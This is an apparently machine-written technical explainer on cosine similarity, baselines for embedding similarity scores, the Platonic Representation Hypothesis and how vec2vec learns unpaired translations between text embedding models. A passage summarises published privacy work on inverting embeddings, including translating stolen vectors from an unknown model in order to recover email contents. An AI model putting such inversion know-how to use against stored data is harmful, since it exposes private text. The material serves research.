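# Cosine similarity and nearest-neighbour matching as tests of whether AI models share one geometry

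## Embeddings, cosine similarity and the claim that models share one geometry

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that an AI model assigns to an input such as a sentence or an image. A text embedding model typically outputs several hundred to a few thousand numbers per sentence, and no single number means much by itself. Training places inputs with similar content near each other, so the useful information is in a vector's position relative to the others. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which the vector for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and farther from the one for "molasses". Search systems use this property by embedding a query, comparing it with the stored embeddings of many documents and returning the closest matches.

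The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) point out in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* that rotating, reflecting or rescaling both vectors together leaves the cosine unchanged. Adding the same vector to both generally changes it.

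### Two clouds with the same shape

Suppose that model A assigns two-dimensional embeddings to three words: cat = (1, 0), dog = (0.8, 0.6) and car = (0, 1). All three have length 1, so the cosines are simply the dot products: 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and car, 0 for cat and car. Model B is a copy of A after a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). Its embeddings are cat = (0, 1), dog = (−0.6, 0.8) and car = (−1, 0). Within B the cosines are again 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The cosines across the two models look like this:

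| | B: cat | B: dog | B: car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cat | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |
| A: dog | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| A: car | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The diagonal holds the matched pairs, which are the two models' embeddings of the same input, and they all score 0. The only score of 1 is between A's "car" and B's "cat". Matching each word in A to its closest vector in B would give "cat" all three times. Yet the words relate to each other in exactly the same way in both models. A turn of 60 degrees would have put every matched pair at 0.5, and a half turn at −1, so the cross-model cosine reflects only how one model's vectors happen to be oriented relative to the other's. A rotation or reflection of this kind is an orthogonal map, which preserves all lengths and angles within a space.

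Real models differ in this way and in others, including their number of dimensions. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers, one of which encodes "fluffy Persian cat" as 512 numbers and the other as 2,048. The cosine between those two vectors is undefined. Even when the dimensions match, the cosine is usually uninformative. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, compared text embedding models built on different base networks and found average cosines between −0.03 and 0.04 for the same text. The raw cosines were higher, from 0.38 to 0.68, among three models built on BERT, an older language model, presumably because their common starting point left them with partly shared coordinates.

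Two sets of embeddings can agree substantially even when the raw cosines between them are low. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 words that appear in both FastText and Word2Vec, two older sets of word embeddings trained on different data. The average cosine between the two vectors for the same word was 0.01. The researchers then drew 300 words as anchors and replaced each word's vector with the list of its cosines to those anchors, computed separately in each space. The average cosine rose to 0.86, and a word's nearest neighbour in the other space was usually the same word. Using this method requires knowing in advance which 300 vectors in one space correspond to which 300 in the other.

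### The hypothesis and its stronger version

Results like these led Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) to propose, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when their objectives, data and modalities (text, images and so on) differ. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. According to the hypothesis, a photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, and a model that learns enough from either kind of data will recover the structure of the reality that produced it.

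Huh and colleagues compare models' kernels rather than comparing vectors across models directly. A model's kernel is the table of dot products between its own embeddings: K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩. On their project page, they count two representations as the same if their kernels agree on corresponding inputs, so that the words "apple" and "orange" are about as similar in a text model as pictures of the two fruits are in a vision model. Models A and B above have identical kernels. Conversely, if two sets of embeddings have exactly the same dot products, some orthogonal map carries one set onto the other (after padding the shorter vectors with zeros if their dimensions differ).

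Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to get close to the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also analyse an idealised case in which the world consists of discrete events and each kind of observation preserves all the information about them. In this case, a family of models that learn which observations occur together will all arrive at the same kernel, up to an additive constant. The kernel's entries measure how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance.

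The proof assumes that observations lose no information, but real ones do. The word "apple", for example, doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green. Huh and colleagues concede this, and also that the models they tested were similar but not the same, with an overlap between vision and language models' neighbour lists that reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the four authors, objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions used in that comparison contain very similar information by design, while much else in the world is hard to translate. *Reality and Practice*, a reply from philosophy, accepts the observed convergence and the comparison of kernels, but argues that kernels are purely relational, so nothing in the mathematics requires an ideal object behind the data. That objection does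 not affect the empirical claim, which is the one that a measurement can test.

Jha and colleagues propose what they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is narrower than the original hypothesis because it covers only networks with the same objective and modality, though with different data and architectures. It is stronger because it claims that these networks converge to a universal latent space and that a translation between their embeddings can be learned without any examples of matching vectors. Huh and colleagues had already suggested that convergence might allow mappings "even without paired data". Jha and colleagues built a method, vec2vec, that learns such a translation from two unmatched sets of embeddings. On their project page, they go further and state that all encoders learn nearly the same representations. A working translator is not enough to establish this,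 because "the same" can mean several things.

### Four meanings of "the same geometry"

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the original hypothesis as convergence to one representation "up to some transform", and notes that this can be made precise in various ways. Researchers use at least four of them.

The strictest condition is that the distance between the embeddings of any two inputs is the same in both models, perhaps after rescaling one whole space by a constant. Models A and B meet this condition.

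A looser requirement is that the models agree on the order of the distances. If a third model moved "dog" to (0.9, 0.3) and left the other words where A has them, the distances would change, but cat and dog would still be the closest pair and cat and car the farthest. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) measures this agreement using triplets, each made up of one input and two others picked at random. The score is the share of triplets in which both models place the same one of those two closer to the first input. Unrelated models agree about half the time. The order constrains the arrangement more tightly as points are added. Soares and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, it eventually fixes the whole arrangement up to rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale.

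Two models can also share nearest neighbours, meaning that the k inputs closest to any given input are the same in both. For a single value of k, this is weaker than agreement on order, because it ignores how inputs are ranked within the list and outside it. Soares and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, perfect triplet agreement is equivalent to identical neighbour lists at every k from 1 to two less than the number of points. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that vision and language models agree significantly on which inputs are near each other but not on the local distances.

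Finally, "the same geometry" can have a much weaker meaning, that some map takes each embedding in one model to the embedding of the same input in the other. Let model C be model A with its second coordinate tripled, so that cat = (1, 0), dog = (0.8, 1.8) and car = (0, 3). The map from A to C is linear, and dividing the second coordinate by three undoes it exactly.

| | A | B (A rotated) | C (A stretched) |
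|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from cat to dog | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| Distance from dog to car | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| Distance from cat to car | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Nearest neighbour of dog | cat | cat | car |

A perfect translator from A to C exists, but the distances and their order differ between the two, and the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat" in A and "car" in C.

In high dimensions, the existence of a linear map between two models' embeddings may be no evidence that the models share a geometry. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are data points, any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score. (Full rank here means that no embedding is a weighted sum of the others.) This happens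 because a linear map can send any such set of vectors exactly onto any other. For example, if two models each produce full-rank, 768-dimensional embeddings of the same 768 texts, one linear map will fit the correct pairs perfectly, and another will fit them perfectly after the labels are shuffled. Such a map is evidence of shared geometry only if it also matches texts that were not used to fit it.

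Researchers disagree about which maps should count. In the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report one camp's argument that any invertible linear map should count, because the next layer of a network could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues argue that only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling should count, because training is sensitive to the uneven stretching that other linear maps allow and distances between examples carry useful information. The answer probably depends on the purpose. Uneven stretching is acceptable when moving a tool between models, but it is harder to reconcile with a claim that the models share one geometry.

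The strong hypothesis is substantive because the learner isn't given known pairs and can use only the shapes of the two clouds. That is enough for A and B, because the triangle's three sides have different lengths, so laying one triangle on the other identifies every word. But matching A to C in the same way, shortest side to shortest side, puts "cat" on "car". A map that works exists, but the shapes lead to the wrong one. If the test of success is a good one, success without pairs would therefore be evidence of shared structure, whereas a map fitted to known pairs may not be.

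### Why the question matters

One practical reason is that researchers who study the inside of language models usually have to rebuild their tools for each new model. These tools include probes, which read a property like positive sentiment off a model's internal vectors. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved such tools between smaller and larger models of the same family with affine maps (a linear map plus a shift). Starting from a transferred component cut the compute needed to train its counterpart in the larger model by as much as half. They take this as support for only a weak form of universality. For example, vectors meant to switch the language of a model's answers transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

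Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted linear maps between 110 ordered pairs of models from five families, using each pair's internal vectors for the same unlabelled prompts. They then used the maps to carry over a direction that scores candidate answers for correctness. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the carried direction recovered 77% of the accuracy gain from the target model's own direction on one question set, but only 16% on another. Adding unlabelled prompts of the kind the direction is used on raised these figures to 98% and 88%. It also brought a carried sentiment probe from about 8 percentage points below the target's own probe to level with it. When the map was fitted only on grade-school mathematics problems, the sentiment probe was right 57.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A useful map therefore exists between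 these models, but a fitted map is reliable only on prompts like those used to fit it. Armstrong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which directions carried across model families often changed behaviour no more than random directions did.

The other reason is privacy, because many organisations store embeddings in databases on the assumption that nobody can recover the text from them. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained an existing attack on a commercial OpenAI embedding model and recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly, apart from letter case and stray whitespace. Their attacker has to know which model produced the vectors and be able to query it. If the strong hypothesis holds, an attacker needs neither, and could translate the vectors of an unknown model into the space of a known one and attack them there. Jha and colleagues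 did this with 50 emails from the Enron corpus. For some pairs of models, a language model used as a judge rated the output as revealing information about up to 80% of the emails.

In both uses, a high similarity score can easily be mistaken for confirmation. Gröger and colleagues insist that a score means nothing without a baseline, such as the score after shuffling which input goes with which. A cosine of 0.9 in a space that training has built for the purpose likewise needs to be backed by a measurement that would come out differently if the claim were false.

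## What an average cosine score measures

A common way to grade a translator between two models is to average the cosines between its outputs and the true target embeddings. Whether an average of 0.9 is good depends on the average cosine between unrelated vectors in the same space.

If embeddings pointed in random directions, the cosine between unrelated ones would be about zero. For two vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1. If every direction is equally likely, each square has the same average, which must be 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.036 in 768, a common size for text embeddings. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 between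 unrelated texts would be more than five standard deviations from the mean.

Unrelated texts can have a high cosine in real embeddings. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a post on a forum of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the user GiliGold listed scores from a multilingual version of E5, a popular text embedding model. "Armadillo" and "read" scored 0.79, and the nonsense string "ajkshdk" scored 0.82 with "here". Tacheny's *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared six embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one model and 0.189 under another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or more, whereas a version of E5 gave 82.6% of the pairs a cosine that high and another model, all-mpnet, gave 17.5%.

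### The shared offset and the constant guess

The main reason is that a model's embeddings share an offset. Their average is not zero but some vector m, and each embedding is m plus a part of its own. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that cosines are dot products, and let m be the mean of the scaled vectors. The average cosine over all pairs x and y is then the dot product of the two averages:

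average of x · y = m · m = ‖m‖²

‖m‖² includes each vector's pairing with itself, but among thousands of vectors those pairs barely affect it, so it closely approximates the average cosine of mismatched pairs.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured both sides of this equation in three language models trained on code. The lowest average cosine between random programs at any layer was 0.74 in the first model, 0.84 in the second and 0.94 in the third. The lowest ratio of the mean vector's length to the average length of the vectors was 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97, which gives squares of 0.72, 0.85 and 0.94. The squares don't match the cosines exactly, presumably because Diera and colleagues took the mean without first scaling the vectors to length 1.

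Now consider a translator that has learned nothing about individual texts and outputs the same vector every time: c = m/‖m‖, the direction of the mean. Its average cosine with the targets is

average of c · x = c · m = ‖m‖² / ‖m‖ = ‖m‖

No constant output scores higher than one along m, because c · m is largest when c points in that direction. So if mismatched pairs average 0.70, a translator that ignores its input and always outputs the mean direction scores √0.70, or about 0.84. Its score is higher because only the target deviates from the mean direction, while in a mismatched pair both vectors do. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, a baseline that used optimal transport (matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost) scored 0.83 against E5 targets for some pairs of models but ranked the correct partner little better than chance.

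Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine of random pairs in 19 models. The table shows five of them, with the constant guess computed as the square root of that average. The first, second and fourth were trained to produce embeddings, and the other two are ordinary language models. The last column gives the share of the total variance that lies in a single coordinate.

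| Model | Mismatched pairs, ‖m‖² | Constant guess, ‖m‖ | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.56 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.76 | 15.0% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.83 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 41.1% |

An average of 0.80 would therefore be a strong result with all-MiniLM-L6 as the target and worse than a constant with E5-large.

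The offset also depends on the texts. For all-mpnet-base, random pairs had an average cosine of 0.016 on Parupudi's seven benchmark datasets, but *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) reports 0.11 for about six million Reddit comments. The constant guess would score 0.13 on the benchmarks and 0.33 on Reddit, so a baseline has to be computed on the same texts as the score it is compared with.

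### Why E5's scores are so high

On Hugging Face's *E5-large* page, E5's developers say that cosines between about 0.7 and 1.0 are expected and attribute them to a low training temperature. E5 was trained to pick the right passage for a query out of a batch. The training loss divides each cosine by the temperature, 0.01, and exponentiates the result. The loss is small once the right passage accounts for most of the total. At this temperature, a lead of 0.1 over a wrong passage becomes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The loss can therefore be very low with right passages at 0.85 and wrong ones at 0.75, and lowering the wrong scores further barely reduces it. This explains why scores can stay in a narrow band, but not why the band lies near the top rather than around zero, which probably depends on where the model started.

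The developers add that only the relative order of the scores matters for search. Tacheny's results support this. The E5 model in that comparison had some of the least calibrated scores, but its ordering of the pairs matched the human ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.864. The raw scores from all-mpnet were closest to the human scale, but its ordering matched the ratings least well, at 0.813.

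An offset that queries and candidates share can raise all the cosine scores without changing which candidate comes first. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that sorting vectors of length 1 by cosine gives the same order as sorting them by distance, because ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y). Shifting all the points by the same vector leaves every distance unchanged.

### From raw to centred scores

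Centring means subtracting the mean from every embedding. To see how it changes a score, write a target as x = m + a and the translator's output for the same text as y = m + b, where a and b are the parts that vary from text to text. Then

x · y = ‖m‖² + m · a + m · b + a · b

The two middle terms vanish in the average over all texts, because deviations from a mean average to zero. Since x and y have length 1, the average squared length of the deviations is 1 − ‖m‖². If all of them have roughly that length, then a · b is about 1 − ‖m‖² times the cosine between a and b. This gives

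raw = ‖m‖² + (1 − ‖m‖²) × centred

where "raw" is the average cosine of matched pairs before centring and "centred" is the average afterwards.

If mismatched pairs average 0.70, a raw score of 0.85 corresponds to a centred score of 0.50, or an angle of 60 degrees, and a raw score of 0.70 corresponds to zero. If mismatched pairs average only 0.30, the same 0.85 corresponds to a centred score of 0.79. Dar (2025) warns in *mini-vec2vec* that centred scores understate the similarity in the original space, because the mean makes up about 30% to 70% of each vector's length. When the mean makes up 70%, a centred score of 0.50 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.75.

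A centred score that looks low can still be good evidence. If the centred vectors filled 768 dimensions evenly, a score of 0.50 would be about 14 standard deviations above chance, even though the raw score of 0.85 is barely above the 0.84 that a constant guess gets.

The formula assumes that the translator's outputs have the same mean as the targets and that the deviations from the mean have similar lengths in both. The constant guess violates both assumptions, because its outputs have mean m/‖m‖ rather than m and do not deviate from it. The formula would convert its raw score of 0.84 into a centred score of 0.46, even though it has learned nothing about any text. Converting a published raw score this way is therefore unreliable without a check that the outputs vary as much as the targets do.

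Moving a translator's outputs only partway toward the mean can also raise its raw score. For the translator with a raw score of 0.85 and a centred score of 0.50, halving every deviation b and rescaling the outputs to length 1 raises the raw score to 0.88 but leaves the centred score at 0.50. Training that rewards raw cosine therefore favours outputs close to the mean when the translator can predict the deviations only poorly.

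### When a few directions dominate

Embeddings can remain unevenly spread across directions after their mean is subtracted. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found that older word embeddings shared a mean vector between a sixth and a half as long as the word vectors were on average. After subtracting it, much of the squared length of most vectors still lay in about 8 of 300 dimensions. The leading directions partly encoded how common a word is.

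The effect was stronger inside language models. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, showed that the models' word vectors lay in a narrow cone, and that the average cosine between two random words in the last layer of GPT-2 was almost 1. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of this similarity to individual coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could compute each coordinate's contribution. In two layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, a single coordinate supplied about 99% or more of the average cosine between random words.

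Timkey and van Schijndel distinguish two ways a coordinate can dominate cosine similarity. If its value is large but nearly constant, it adds about the same amount to every cosine, and the other coordinates still determine which pairs score higher. If its value varies widely, it also affects which pairs look similar. To tell these cases apart, they deleted the coordinate with the largest contribution and recomputed the cosines. The new cosines explained only about 5% of the variance in the old ones in the second-to-last layer of BERT, but 99.8% in Word2Vec. The coordinates that dominated the cosine had less influence on the models' predictions.

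Parupudi's measurements show that the two problems don't always occur together in newer models either. E5-large has a large offset, but its largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance. Qwen2.5-7B has a smaller offset, but 15% of its variance is in one coordinate. Nine of the 19 models had more than 1% of their variance in one coordinate. Removing the ten leading directions from these nine raised the average rank correlation between their cosines and reference similarity labels from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten models, the same step lowered the correlation by 0.014, because their leading directions carried information about meaning.

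Even after centring, a translation score can be high because the vectors vary much more along some coordinates than others. Suppose one coordinate holds 41% of the squared length of every centred vector, which is the average share in GPT-2. A translator that correctly predicts only the sign of this coordinate, and outputs zero for the rest, just sorts the texts into two groups, yet its centred cosine is √0.41, or about 0.64.

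### Scaling that training leaves open

In some models, the cosine between two embeddings depends on an arbitrary choice. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) makes this argument about recommender systems. These systems assign a vector to each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

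Suppose two items are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user is (1, 2). The user's dot products with the items are 3 and −1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying every item's first coordinate by 3 and dividing every user's by 3 changes the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (1/3, 2). The dot products are still 3 and −1, so every prediction is the same, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. Dividing the items' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 would instead have made the cosine −0.8.

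Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on the loss. Steck and colleagues analyse a linear model in which X is a table of users' past choices and training fits matrices A and B so that XABᵀ approximates X. If the loss penalises large values of the product ABᵀ, then replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, does not change the loss. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every two different items zero. If the loss penalises the user and item vectors separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, so the cosines are unique. They leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They prove their results only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

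Bouhsine accepts the result but blames the training objective rather than the cosine. If training keeps the item vectors at length 1, they can no longer be rescaled freely, because an uneven rescaling will generally change some of their lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed their directions. Bouhsine's proof overlooks cases where the changes in different coordinates cancel. The items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) keep length 1 if their first coordinates grow by a factor of 1.22 and their second coordinates shrink by a factor of 0.71, yet their cosine goes from 0 to 0.5. Such cancellation is unlikely when there are many more items than dimensions.

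The argument is therefore probably weak for the final outputs of models like E5, which were trained using cosines. It is stronger for vectors taken from inside a network. It may also apply to a learned latent, if the map out of it can undo a rescaling.

### Subtracting the mean, or comparing with mismatched pairs

Centring removes the offset. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) gives an example from research on stability, which tests whether repeated training runs find the same vectors. After centring, the average cosine among cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 in a language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in a vision model. Before centring, a method could get part of a high stability score just by keeping its vectors near the mean.

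*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that K centred vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. This follows from expanding the squared length of their sum, which is zero because they are centred. The average is close to zero when K is large, so a near-zero average cosine between mismatched pairs after centring is no evidence that the remaining geometry is evenly spread or meaningful.

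Centring can also introduce a distortion. A text whose embedding lies near the mean has only a small deviation from it, and taking a cosine scales that deviation, including its noise, to the same length as all the others. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) describes a collection of stories in which centring reversed a real effect because one of the groups being compared lay closer to the mean. Some dependence on text length also remained after centring. The choice of mean matters too, because a set of medical notes centred on the mean of general web text will still share an offset.

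More aggressive corrections risk discarding information, the problem Parupudi found in evenly spread models. Whitening rescales the cloud until it has the same variance in every direction. Full whitening made every model perform worse in the panel that *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested.

The other correction keeps the raw cosines and subtracts a baseline. Ethayarajh did this when measuring how similar a word's vectors are in different sentences. If a word's vectors have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words. The equivalent for a translator is to shuffle the targets, compute the average cosine between outputs and wrong targets, and subtract it from the matched average. The constant guess averages 0.84 with both the matched and the shuffled targets, so its corrected score is zero. This control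 also needs fewer assumptions than the conversion formula. If the outputs have mean m′ and the targets have mean m, the shuffled average is m′ · m, and subtracting it leaves the average of a · b, however long the deviations a and b are.

The difference is hard to compare across spaces. Under the formula's assumptions, it equals (1 − ‖m‖²) times the centred score, so it cannot exceed 0.30 in a space where mismatched pairs average 0.70. A centred score of 0.50 would give a difference of 0.15 in that space and 0.49 in a space like that of all-MiniLM-L6. Dividing each difference by 1 − ‖m‖² for its space puts them on the same scale.

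A more basic limitation is that a coarse feature can produce a large difference between matched and mismatched pairs. The translator that predicts only the sign of one coordinate scores 0.64 on matched pairs and, if both signs are equally common, 0 on mismatched ones. It passes the control easily, although half the candidates fit each output exactly as well as the correct one. Topic or text length could have the same effect in practice. In one of the models Diera and colleagues studied, the similarity between programs in a given language and English problem descriptions tracked the typical length of code in that language, with a rank correlation as high as 0.96 at some layers. Shuffling only among texts of similar length or topic makes the control stricter, but only for the features the researcher thought to match. Ranking the correct partner against all the other candidates doesn't require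 the researcher to choose these features in advance.

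## How vec2vec builds a common space without paired examples

Jha and colleagues presented vec2vec at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They frame the problem as the attack on stolen embeddings described earlier, where M₁ is the unknown model and M₂ is the one the attacker can run on any text. They also assume the attacker knows roughly what the hidden documents are, for example that they are English text.

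Most earlier methods for matching two sets of embeddings assume that both models have embedded the same, or nearly the same, texts. Each unknown vector then has a match in a known list, and the task is to find it. A vec2vec translator must generate the target vector because it has no such list.

### Adapters and a shared backbone

The translator has five parts. The input adapters A₁ and A₂ map the embeddings of the two models into a common space. The shared backbone T maps this space to itself, and its output is the learned latent. The output adapters B₁ and B₂ map a latent back to an embedding of model 1 or model 2. Combining these parts gives four functions, each read from right to left:

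F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ (translates model 1 to model 2)

F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂ (translates model 2 to model 1)

R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁ (returns model 1's embedding to its own space)

R₂ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₂ (returns model 2's embedding to its own space)

Each output adapter therefore receives latents from both models. B₂, for example, has to decode model 2's latents in R₂ and model 1's latents in F₁. It can do both well only if both models' latents encode information in the same way.

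All five parts are multilayer perceptrons, which alternate matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions. Networks that translate images usually use convolutions, which exploit the relationship between neighbouring pixels, but Jha and colleagues point out that an embedding's coordinates have no such spatial order. The nonlinear functions let the translator bend and stretch a space as well as rotate it, so a successful vec2vec translation doesn't prove that two models' spaces differ only by a rotation.

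### What each loss rewards

In adversarial training, a generator network produces artificial examples and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator misclassifies, which brings the distribution of its examples closer to that of the real ones.

In vec2vec the translator is the generator. Let x be an embedding from model 1, drawn from a distribution p, and y an embedding from model 2, drawn from q. A discriminator D₁ receives real embeddings y and translations F₁(x), and outputs the probability that a vector is real. The standard adversarial loss is

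L_GAN(D₁, F₁) = E[log D₁(y)] + E[log(1 − D₁(F₁(x)))]

where E is the average over the embeddings. The discriminator's training raises this quantity and the translator's training lowers it. If translations and real embeddings have exactly the same distribution, the discriminator can do no better than answer 1/2 every time.

A second discriminator, D₂, does the same for translations in the other direction. Two more, D₁ˡ and D₂ˡ, act on the latents T(A₁(x)) and T(A₂(y)). No original latents exist for these to imitate, so their purpose is to make the latents of the two models indistinguishable from each other. The adversarial loss is the sum of all four terms:

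L_adv = L_GAN(D₁, F₁) + L_GAN(D₂, F₂) + L_GAN(D₁ˡ, T ∘ A₁) + L_GAN(D₂ˡ, T ∘ A₂)

These terms concern whole clouds of vectors. A translator could satisfy them while sending every text to the vector of some other text, so Jha and colleagues add three further losses. The reconstruction loss is

L_rec = E‖R₁(x) − x‖² + E‖R₂(y) − y‖²

The reconstruction loss is low if an embedding changes little when it is mapped into the latent space and back to its own space, so it rewards latents that keep the embedding's information. It does not require the two models to use the latent space in the same way. One model's latents could lie in one region and the other's in another, with B₁ and B₂ each learning to decode its own region. The latent discriminators penalise this solution because they could easily distinguish the two regions.

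Cycle consistency applies the same idea to a round trip through the other model's space:

L_CC = E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

vec2vec trains its translators so that converting an embedding to the other model's space and back recovers the original. This penalises translators that merge different texts, because the return translation could not separate them again. Jha and colleagues call this an unsupervised proxy for training on known pairs, but it is imperfect because a wrong translation can also be reversible.

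The last loss, vector space preservation, compares the dot products within a batch of B embeddings before and after translation. With x and y standing for embeddings throughout, it is

L_VSP = (1/B) Σᵢ Σⱼ [(xᵢ · xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ))² + (yᵢ · yⱼ − F₂(yᵢ) · F₂(yⱼ))²]

The vector space preservation loss is low if two texts that are similar in one model remain equally similar after translation. It needs no paired examples because it compares each batch only with its own translation. Comparing the dot products of the x batch with those of the translated y batch, entry by entry, would make no sense for unpaired data, since x₃ and y₃ come from different texts.

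The weights λ set the balance among these losses, and training solves

L_gen = λ_rec L_rec + λ_CC L_CC + λ_VSP L_VSP

min over the translator, max over the discriminators, of L_adv + λ_gen L_gen

### How the losses work together

The earlier three-word example, in which model B's vectors are model A's after a quarter turn, shows why the method needs several losses. We can compare three translators from A to B, each with a return translator that exactly undoes it. The first applies the quarter turn. The second sends A's "cat" to B's "dog", A's "dog" to B's "car" and A's "car" to B's "cat". The third leaves every vector unchanged.

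| Translator | Outputs match B's cloud | Round trip returns the input | Dot products preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong words | yes | yes | no |
| No change | no | yes | yes |

The second translator maps every word to the wrong vector, but its outputs are exactly B's three vectors, so a discriminator could not detect the errors. They show up only in the dot products. The cosine of cat and dog falls from 0.8 to 0.6, that of dog and car falls from 0.6 to 0, and that of cat and car rises from 0 to 0.8. The first half of L_VSP is then 2 × (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.64) / 3, or about 0.69, compared with 0 for the quarter turn. The third translator preserves every dot product but puts the vectors in the wrong place, which the discriminator can detect.

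If the three words formed an equilateral triangle, the second translator would pass every test in the table. A million text embeddings are unlikely to be exactly symmetric, but training could still settle on a wrong matching that nearly preserves the dot products.

The losses also conflict when the two models have different geometries. Suppose mismatched pairs have an average dot product of 0.70 in the source model and 0.30 in the target. A translator whose outputs exactly match the target's distribution must lower the dot products by 0.40 on average, so their squared change averages at least 0.16. No translator can then minimise both the adversarial loss and L_VSP. The compromise depends on how the losses are weighted, and the outputs may retain some of the source model's geometry. This could be one reason why a translation can identify the right text without coming very close to its true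 vector.

### What the system sees in training

The training texts come from Natural Questions, a dataset of user queries with answers from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues drew two disjoint sets, each with one million 64-token passages (a token is a word or part of a word). One model embedded the first set and the other embedded the second. The translator therefore trains on two million vectors, no two of which come from the same text, and none of its losses measures the distance between a translation and its true target.

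The main experiments cover all ten pairs of five text embedding models. E5, GTE and Stella are built on BERT, GTR on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. Jha and colleagues also trained translators to and from CLIP, a model of images and text, and between GTE and a much larger model from the Qwen family.

The two sets of passages are unpaired but very similar, because both are sampled from the same dataset and have about the same mix of topics, writing styles and lengths. Passages from one Wikipedia article could presumably also land in both sets. An attacker who knows only that some stolen embeddings represent English text would have a harder task. If the stolen vectors came from medical records and the attacker's own came from Wikipedia, the two sets of vectors should be distributed differently even if the same model produced them, and the adversarial loss would push translated medical records towards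 encyclopedia passages. Jha and colleagues tested finished translators on tweets and medical records, but they trained all of them on Natural Questions.

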